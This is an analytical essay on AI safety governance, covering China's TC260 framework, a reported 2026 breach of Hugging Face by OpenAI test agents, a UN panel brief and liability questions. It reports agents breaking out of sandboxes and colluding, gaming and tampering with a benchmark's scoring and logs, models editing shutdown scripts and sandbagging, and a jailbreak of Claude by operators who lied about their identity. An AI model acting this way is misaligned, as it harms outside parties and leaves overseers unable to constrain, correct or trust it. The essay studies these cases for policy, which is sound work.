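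*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares the Chinese categories with those of the International AI Safety Report and treats the frameworks as complementary. An incident form could record both the location of the weakness, which would help an engineer decide what to repair, and the intent, which would help the police decide whether to look for a suspect.

### How loss of control moved up the framework

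Version 1.0 lists loss of control to AI last among the ethical risks. TC260 says that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The only technical measure it assigns to this risk is that AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. These could help a hospital shut down a faulty system, but they would be of little use against one that had already copied itself to other people's computers.

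Version 2.0 of the framework gave the subject more weight. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points to a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control and recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages. Version 2.0 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

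Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to describe a different risk, that terrorists will gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This would be misuse, and it could happen even with a model that follows every instruction.

In version 3.0, preventing loss of control is one of five governing principles, and the possibility of AI escaping human control altogether is now a derivative risk. But TC260 treats several related behaviours as present weaknesses in models, including taking permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test. In other cases, models trying to improve their test scores escaped from isolation and broke into real external systems.

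TC260 does not name the models, though the last example matches the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The new entry is more useful than the old one because engineers can test whether a model edits a shutdown script, while they have no agreed way to test whether it is self-aware.

### Grading, emergencies and human takeover

Version 1.0 of the framework recommends grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those that exceed a certain computing capacity or serve particular sectors. Version 2.0 added five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people use it. A dosing chatbot would probably move up a level if it spread from one clinic to every hospital in the country, even if the model stayed the same.

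TC260 recommends a national emergency response mechanism with plans and regular drills, and a system for sharing reports of vulnerabilities and incidents. AI service providers should report incidents promptly to the authorities and maintain a minimum level of service during a fault or an attack. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product.

Organisations in sensitive areas such as government and health should avoid relying completely on AI. They should record when staff reject its decisions, study why, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A hospital that lets an agent manage its waiting list would need staff who can still run the list by hand. Records of rejected decisions could also reveal a fault before it injures anyone, which most incident reporting cannot do.

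Version 3.0 adds an appendix on managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to managing employees. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. Under these rules, the hospital's agent might have needed approval before marking patients as having declined treatment. But approval helps only if the person can check the request, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had almost no way to do so.

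### Which measures are binding

None of the three versions is binding in itself. Bengio and colleagues list version 2.0 among voluntary guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, suggests that the internet regulator has become cautious about new binding rules and keeps its influence through the framework's annual updates.

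Chinese regulations, including measures on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content, cover some of the same topics as the framework. A company that omits a required label may break the law, but the framework only advises companies to hold emergency drills.

The framework's advice can quickly become standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

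Rules for agents are at an earlier stage. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, describes a policy that three government bodies issued in May 2026. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It says developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Until the standard is finished, much of the framework's detailed advice on agents remains voluntary.

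In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a voluntary framework with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

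### China's proposals to other countries

China wants the United Nations to lead international work on AI safety. Version 1.0 already supported a new UN institution for AI governance and suggested studying an alliance on AI safety that would give developing countries more say. In 2025 China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Version 3.0 names this organisation as a platform for agreeing on rules and technical standards, and calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risks.

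The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a longer case for a UN-centred system. Experts from China and abroad contributed to it, led by one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the University of Cambridge. They argue that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders, and they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures are weaker support than they seem because they come from the OECD's monitor of news reports, which also counts misuse and job cuts.

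On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 came out, a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He added that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Ten days later, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

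Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for a domestic audience. They note that version 2.0 appeared during China's cybersecurity week. The initiative China presented at the UN the following week, they say, was a fairly vague call for other countries to spread AI through their economies as China does. They see the framework as an example for other governments to follow, but not as the basis for a specific agreement.

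### The gap between framework and practice

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about AI risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Priorities matter especially when a framework contains dozens of risks. Sheehan and Singer observe that China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they expect this to continue. They also judged in 2025 that China emphasised development over safety in both rhetoric and practice, that its technical standards were immature, and that its system for evaluating the most advanced models lagged behind America's.

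The May 2026 policy on agents reflects the same priorities. Geopolitechs reads it as typical Chinese industrial policy that acknowledges the risks but makes clear that China will not miss the commercial opportunity. Competition may also weaken existing rules. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates a national safety standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. It warns that the standard's stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

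Chinese developers increasingly release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Version 2.0 warned that a flaw in such a model could spread to every product built on it, but Sheehan and Singer found its remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of the problem. TC260 now acknowledges that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. A company can recall a faulty dosing chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot use one-click control on the copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

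## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and the UN scientific panel

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from isolation while trying to improve their test scores, much as TC260 describes. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. In September, a UN scientific panel presented the breach as evidence that capable agents can pursue goals their developers never gave them. Critics replied that the panel had mistaken a company's negligence for a flaw in its software.

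### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an AI system can exploit security weaknesses in controlled conditions. Common Dreams reported that their task was to do as well as possible on it. Several OpenAI models took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main one was a highly capable research model, used only internally and comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which makes sense in such a test because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

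OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Instead, the agents communicated with one another, got out of their test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

The damage was limited. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the agents had accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and service credentials, which programs use to log in to one another. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, fixed the weaknesses and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents had also got into other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

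### How OpenAI found out

The security news site CyberScoop reported that the behaviour that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. In that time, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's summary of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, the company had already begun an internal investigation. When it contacted Hugging Face to ask it to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI publicly confirmed its responsibility on 21 July, according to the timeline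 in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

So the victim noticed the attack, responded to it and announced it before the company running the agents knew. This matters for the later dispute because a developer can hardly claim to control its agents if it hasn't noticed them attacking another company.

### What the outside reviewers found

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). METR measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood studies how to keep them under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices working on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were not paid, according to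 noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

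The reviewers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

At least one agent refused to join in. It described another agent's actions as malicious, according to a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there criticised the terms on which OpenAI had given the reviewers access and asked for investigations as independent as those of the NTSB, the American agency that examined Uber's fatal crash.

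OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the period in which it missed the warning signs. It could also redact their report, though Wijk and colleagues state that, beyond the redactions they point out, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that the review would answer specific questions and would not search for every root cause. As a result, there is much better independent evidence about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's managers knew and decided.

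### Similar incidents at other developers

Other developers have had the same problem. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own records and disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. During a test at Meta, a model got onto the internet and attacked a target outside the company, and Google has also confirmed a containment failure. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra launched an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, September 2026). These cases make it unlikely that the breach came from a mistake unique to OpenAI, though the companies may share flawed training and testing practices.

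### Why a better model could make things worse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, appointed by the UN General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel covers non-military AI, and its findings do not need the UN's approval. Its first publication, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), was a general assessment released in July. The panel plans to supplement it with short briefs on new developments.

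The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September and concerned the Hugging Face breach. It drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel released an unedited version so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York that week.

The panel's argument depends on the difference between reliability failures and misalignment. Developers can often reduce reliability failures by making a system more competent or correcting a particular fault. Making a misaligned system better at planning does not solve the problem and can make the system more effective at achieving the wrong goal. Common Dreams quotes the argument at length in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

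The panel also suggests a way to tell the two apart, which is to check whether the agent's actions form a plan, since random mistakes are extremely unlikely to do so. An incompetent agent might connect to the wrong computer by accident, but it would be very unlikely to then use what it found there to fool a scoring program and try to alter the logs.

An investigator can apply this test without knowing how the model works inside. But a consistent pattern of actions shows only that a system was working towards a goal, not whether the goal came from a quirk of training, a badly written task or an instruction that somebody now regrets.

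The panel treats the Hugging Face breach as a clear case of misalignment. The developers had asked the agents to solve cybersecurity problems, but the agents cheated on the evaluation, reaching the internet as an intermediate step, and hid the evidence. The panel traces such behaviour to training, specifically to reward hacking and to *reward tampering*, where a system interferes with the scoring process. The cheat that the agents developed in their first hours looks like reward hacking, while their later work on the scoring program and the logs looks more like reward tampering.

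Some evidence suggests that more capable models do worse in this respect. In the UK simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But this compares only two models, both from OpenAI, which may also have trained them differently. The figures support the panel's claim that capability *can* strengthen unwanted behaviour, but they don't show that it always will. If a developer fixed the goal, a more capable agent might also be better at recognising what its users want.

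### Three conditions and an unanswered question

According to the panel, all three of Bengio's conditions for a loss of control were present together at OpenAI. The misaligned goal was to cheat and conceal the cheating. The agents could find security weaknesses, share what they learned and work together for days. As for the environment, the panel found failures in four layers of OpenAI's defences: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

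The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents but eventually stopped them. The panel calls the breach a warning about one possible route to loss of control, and distinguishes what happened from what more capable agents might do. Stopping the agents once, after several days and partly because the victim noticed, does not show that people could reliably stop agents that are better at hiding.

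The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It notes that some experts consider human extinction plausible and others highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This caution seems right, because a single incident can show what agents are able to do but not how often they will do it. However, it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on the problem.

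The panel reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, as options rather than recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, warned that these practices may not be enough for agents that are harder to monitor. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, strongly supported the brief and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

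In its press release, the UN panel conceded that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the breach was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But its "more insidious and grave concern" was that today's training can produce agents that have their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do.

### The case for calling it misconduct

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel got these priorities the wrong way round. They say the breach was a company's failure of secure design and oversight, and that the panel turned it into a technical mystery requiring technical solutions. For example, they object to the panel's wording that "agent activity" caused a piece of OpenAI's software to fail, which they say moves the blame from the people who built and ran the agents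 to the agents themselves.

They also question why the panel chose this case first. They say that by selecting an incident with agents and treating it as an example of "loss of control", the panel presents agents as a new kind of technology with new kinds of risk. They say it then neglects the ordinary question of who built the system and what incentives its builders had to be careful. They accuse AI companies of opportunism, because reports of startling machine behaviour also advertise how powerful the machines are.

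The objection about the choice of case is partly fair. A UN panel could have started with something that affects more people, such as wrong medical advice or biased hiring. But agents raise a new security problem. A security weakness is ordinarily a risk only if an attacker comes looking for it, but OpenAI had filled its system with hundreds of agents trained to look for weaknesses. That makes leaving the system unsecured more careless, and it also means that the agents' behaviour is part of what needs explaining.

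The two sides also overlap, since a person can believe that AI systems might escape human control and still blame the companies. David Krueger, the researcher who objects to calling AI disasters "accidents", founded a group called Evitable that wants to end what it sees as a race to replace humanity. When OpenAI was praised in July for disclosing the breach, he replied that he would celebrate when AI companies "stop putting my life at risk".

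### Whether the agents did what OpenAI built them to do

Tucker and colleagues claim that, technically, "the system didn't fail at all". They argue that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route.

Some of the evidence fits this description. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes a note in which OpenAI's agents acknowledged that an attack on outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If an honest agent could not complete the task, cheating was the only way to get a good score, and OpenAI had created a situation that rewarded cheating.

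Whether the system failed depends on how one defines malfunction. If the specification was to get the highest score, the agents were trying to meet it. But the system failed badly when judged by the designer's intention, because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking skills and did not want them to attack another company. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

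Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel less than it seems. The panel also thinks that the agents' goals came from training, and it writes that their behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues quote this sentence as an inadequate disclaimer, but it could equally summarise their own position. Both sides believe that OpenAI's choices produced agents that took harmful shortcuts, and "misalignment" is a name for that result.

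Still, about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not take part in the attack. Most of them may have been busy with something else, but at least one considered what was happening and declined. A model that sometimes refuses under the same pressure might learn to refuse more often, so it makes sense to work on the model as well as the test.

The breach required failures in both the agents' isolation and their behavior. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, they would probably still have cheated on ExploitGym, but Hugging Face would have been safe. The weak isolation would probably have harmed nobody that week if the agents had reported that their task was impossible and stopped. OpenAI accepted that both failures were necessary when it concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

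For the actual breach, however, Tucker and colleagues make the stronger case about what OpenAI should have done first. Isolating a test environment is a familiar engineering problem, while nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent has the right goals. OpenAI also had a relevant safeguard that it was not using. It states in its technical report that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own assessment, but it reflects poorly on the company, because it means that OpenAI monitored its customers' agents more closely than its own experimental ones.

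The panel's reading is more persuasive about the future. An agent that cheats inside a secure sandbox already has a tendency to cheat, and its developer may later release it, give it more access or build a more capable version. Better security would have protected Hugging Face in July, but it would not have removed that tendency. The panel worries that safeguards designed today may not work once agents can understand and plan around them.

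### What the agents' own notes can prove

The panel relied on the reasoning that OpenAI's agents wrote out, as language-model agents usually do before they act, and on the agents' messages to one another. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reported that the panel described the agents' conduct as malicious because their written reasoning had identified the actions as unauthorised, yet they carried them out and tried to hide them. The panel also compared some passages to *motivated reasoning*, in which people look for arguments for what they already want to do. Some agents risked getting no reward to help the others, and called this a "sacrifice".

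Tucker and colleagues think this treats text as evidence of a mind. In their view, a model's notes show only which words were plausible given its training data and the context. The panel had said that it used words like "cheat" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind, but the critics argue that it did not keep to this usage.

Some of the objections to the wording are right. "Malicious" normally implies ill will, and nothing in the record shows that the agents wished Hugging Face harm. A story about self-sacrifice is also the sort of thing a model trained on human writing would produce.

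However, the main finding does not depend on any claim about minds. An agent wrote that an action was out of scope, and agents then did it and tried to conceal their cheating. Even if the note was just a plausible continuation of earlier text, it was part of the process that led to the next action, which could be an attack on a real company. A developer could use such notes as a warning without knowing whether the agent understood what it wrote.

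A better reason to be careful with the notes is that 7% of the transcripts METR's reviewers examined were spoofed, so an investigator who trusted every transcript would sometimes be wrong about what happened. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy adds a practical reason in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. A person reading a single transcript may easily spot the problem, but a company with millions of transcripts needs a system that finds the right one in time and alerts somebody. He therefore thinks that reading agents' reasoning, currently a central hope of AI oversight, offers little practical protection.

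The panel's word "malicious" also fits poorly with the usual categories. The International AI Safety Report uses "malicious use" for people who cause harm deliberately, and puts misaligned agents under malfunctions. In Hoffmann's classification, the breach would be an AI failure combined with a failure of human oversight, because no person intended any harm. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incidents monitor, calls the breach a "malfunction", though an AI system wrote the entry and it does not represent the OECD's official view. The panel could have made its point with "unauthorised and concealed", which describes what the agents did more exactly.

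### Whether the targets were too narrow

Acemoglu's diagnosis draws on both sides. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. But he worries that AI companies train models relentlessly to improve on narrow measures, such as users' approval, the number of simple tasks completed and benchmark scores. He thinks this produces a "distorted intelligence" that cheats, hides what it does, flatters users and is overconfident when wrong.

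He also asks whose goals AI should be aligned with, since AI executives have different interests from American workers and people in poorer countries. Perfect obedience to OpenAI would have prevented this breach but would not answer that question.

Acemoglu proposes building AI for particular fields, with simpler and more carefully calibrated measures of success. Better measures would help, because an agent that loses points for cheating has less reason to cheat. Narrowing the field might not help, since ExploitGym already covered a single field and the agents broke out of it while pursuing a single score.

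Some of the qualities involved were general ones. The journalist Fareed Zakaria, quoted in Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, observes that OpenAI had trained its models to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, which most employers also want in their staff. But a persistent agent may keep going when it should stop, and a collaborative one may find unauthorised ways to communicate. A company cannot easily remove these traits without making its agents worse at legitimate work.

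### Whether liability is enough

Tucker and colleagues argue that governments do not need a contested theory about catastrophe to act, because liability for corporate misbehaviour is already enough reason. A court can ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care without deciding whether its agents had goals. Some authorities have begun to ask such questions. A House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records.

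The panel accepts that liability is one way to place the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, but it sees difficulties with proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single company. Causation should be fairly easy to prove here, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible. Reasonable care is harder to judge, because OpenAI might argue that Anthropic and Meta had similar failures and that its precautions were therefore normal for the industry. Courts do not have to accept that defence. In a well-known 1932 American case, the court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though many other tugs had none either.

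A more serious problem is that liability depends on the harm that occurred, and Hugging Face lost relatively little. The cost of investigating the breach and replacing some credentials would be trivial for a company with OpenAI's revenue. The same behaviour could have done far more damage in a hospital or a power station, but a court would not award compensation for that possibility. The victim also has to want to sue, and OpenAI's statement announcing the breach said that the two companies would "partner" to address it (OpenAI, 2026).

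European law might not help either. Hugging Face could not claim under the revised Product Liability Directive because it is a company, and Küsters thinks the AI Act's reporting rules probably do not cover the breach. Both gaps are reasons to change the law, and Tucker and colleagues could reasonably reply that doing so would be easier than solving alignment.

Liability is least useful for the disasters that most worry the panel. A company cannot compensate everyone harmed by a catastrophe, and being liable for more than it is worth gives it no further reason to be careful. The panel mentions insurance as one way to encourage precautions, since an insurer could refuse to cover a company that leaves its test environments insecure. But the insurer would have to know how agents behave during testing, and at present it would mostly have to rely on the developer for that information.

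The same dependence on developers affects the panel. In July, before the breach became public, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, had complained that the panel warned against companies assessing their own safety while relying heavily on evidence from companies or people close to them. They also noted that the panel named its donors, including Germany, Japan and Spain, but did not publish the amounts or its members' individual interests. They said this was not evidence of bias. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had described the realities in the *Preliminary Report* as "independently verified" on the United Nations page announcing it.

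For the September brief, the panel had METR's review and the companies' own accounts, but OpenAI had chosen which week the reviewers would examine. The panel therefore had the most evidence about what the agents did and the least about why OpenAI ignored two months of warnings. This made the panel likely to say more about misalignment than about management, regardless of which mattered more.

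## Two intrusions compared: the Australian Medicare portal and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents. It found that another of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June without being told to. Nine months before the Australian intrusion, hackers had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack targets they had chosen, in a campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002. AI carried out most of both intrusions, but the Australian case looks like a malfunction, while GTG-1002 was plainly misuse. Computer-crime laws fit GTG-1002 well but are poorly suited to the Australian case.

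### From the breach to the apology

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI tested an experimental model by having it research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance, and opened both public and non-public files.

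The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said the agent had also written a small test file to the server, but the company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. However, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Edison, 2026) lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The government has not published the findings of its own review, which might show whether the model retrieved them.

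OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company took another month to tell the government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

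On 5 September, OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers had just reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. When OpenAI made this statement, its security team had known about the Medicare portal for more than three weeks.

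Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. Five days later OpenAI apologised and said its models had accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation, as Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI has since notified the government of a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

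Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated", and that the company's response had not been good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and was checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a law that would make companies report such incidents. It intends to introduce the law in parliament in 2027.

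### A campaign that people directed

Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 in November 2025, two months after detecting it, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China routinely denies sponsoring such attacks. The operators used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

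Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was so autonomous and complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check the claim. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure responsibility. Choosing the targets took little of the effort, but that decision made the campaign an attack.

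Claude also malfunctioned during the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Inventing a drug dose is the same kind of reliability failure, but in this case the failures helped protect the victims. Reducing hallucination therefore makes a model more useful to spies as well as to legitimate users such as hospitals.

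Claude's safeguards also failed. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got around the training by lying about who they were. Claude then did reliably what its users wanted, but not what its developer intended. An incident record that allowed only "misuse" as a cause would omit the safeguard failure, which is the part of the problem that Anthropic could fix.

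### What separates the two cases

The two cases differ in what people did and knew. AI did a large amount of the work in both, so that amount does not distinguish a malfunction from misuse.

| | Medicare portal | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | OpenAI asked for research on medical spending, and nobody told the agent to enter the portal's private files | The operators chose the targets and made the main decisions |
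| Knowledge | OpenAI says it learned of the access in August | The operators knew throughout that they had no permission |
| Benefit | At most, a better answer in an internal test | Confidential information from other organisations |
| Conduct after discovery | OpenAI waited about a month, told the agency and later apologised | The operators never came forward; Anthropic closed their accounts and notified victims |

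Instruction and knowledge matter most because they concern what people decided before the harm occurred. Benefit is a weaker guide, since a spy who steals worthless files has still committed espionage, and OpenAI generally benefits from agents that don't give up easily, even if it gained nothing from this one.

What a company does after discovering a breach does not change the nature of the breach. If OpenAI had notified the Australian government within an hour, its agent would still have opened the files. But the delay can be wrong in itself, though it may not currently be illegal. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that the decision to report was currently up to them.

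### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. A prosecutor must prove that the person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. GTG-1002's operators would meet both requirements if they attacked an Australian computer. They would still have caused the access even though Claude did most of the work, because under the Code a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, similarly applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

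OpenAI's conduct probably contributed substantially to the Medicare breach too, since its staff built the agent and set it to work. But there is no public evidence that anyone there meant it to open the portal's private files or knew that it was doing so. The test file doesn't strengthen the case for prosecution, because the Code requires the same intent and knowledge for unauthorised changes to data.

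The agent acted as if it was trying to get the files, but a court cannot convict it because it is not a person. A court also cannot easily treat the agent's aims as the company's. The Code attributes to a company the acts of its "employee, agent or officer", but "agent" is an old legal term for someone with authority to act on another's behalf, and a court would probably not extend it to software.

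No court has ruled on any of this. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, in an article The New Indian Express ran as *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites the Australian broadcaster ABC as saying that it was probably not a crime. The federal police have not investigated. They said they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That explains why there has been no prosecution but does not establish that OpenAI acted legally.

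The law is therefore of limited use in both cases. It clearly forbids what GTG-1002's operators did, but if they are in China, they are unlikely to be tried in a foreign court. OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney to answer questions, but prosecutors may have nothing to charge the company with.

### Recklessness and negligence

A legislature could require less than intent, such as recklessness. Under the Australian Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it without justification, but recklessness is not currently enough for the basic offence of unauthorised access. American law punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they first accessed it on purpose.

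Whether OpenAI was reckless would depend on what its managers had noticed by June, when the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had already appeared in its research environment. If managers understood that agents were escaping their limits and kept running them with internet access, an offence of reckless access might apply. If nobody had read the warnings, the company was unaware of the risk and so not reckless. A company that monitors its agents badly could therefore benefit from a recklessness rule.

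Negligence avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable company would have noticed and done. A court could ask why OpenAI tested an agent on the open internet without the safeguards it gives its customers. But criminal negligence in Australia requires a very great departure from reasonable care, and a civil claim would require Services Australia to show a loss. Its losses were mostly staff time, and courts are often reluctant to award compensation for financial loss alone. In the United States, victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

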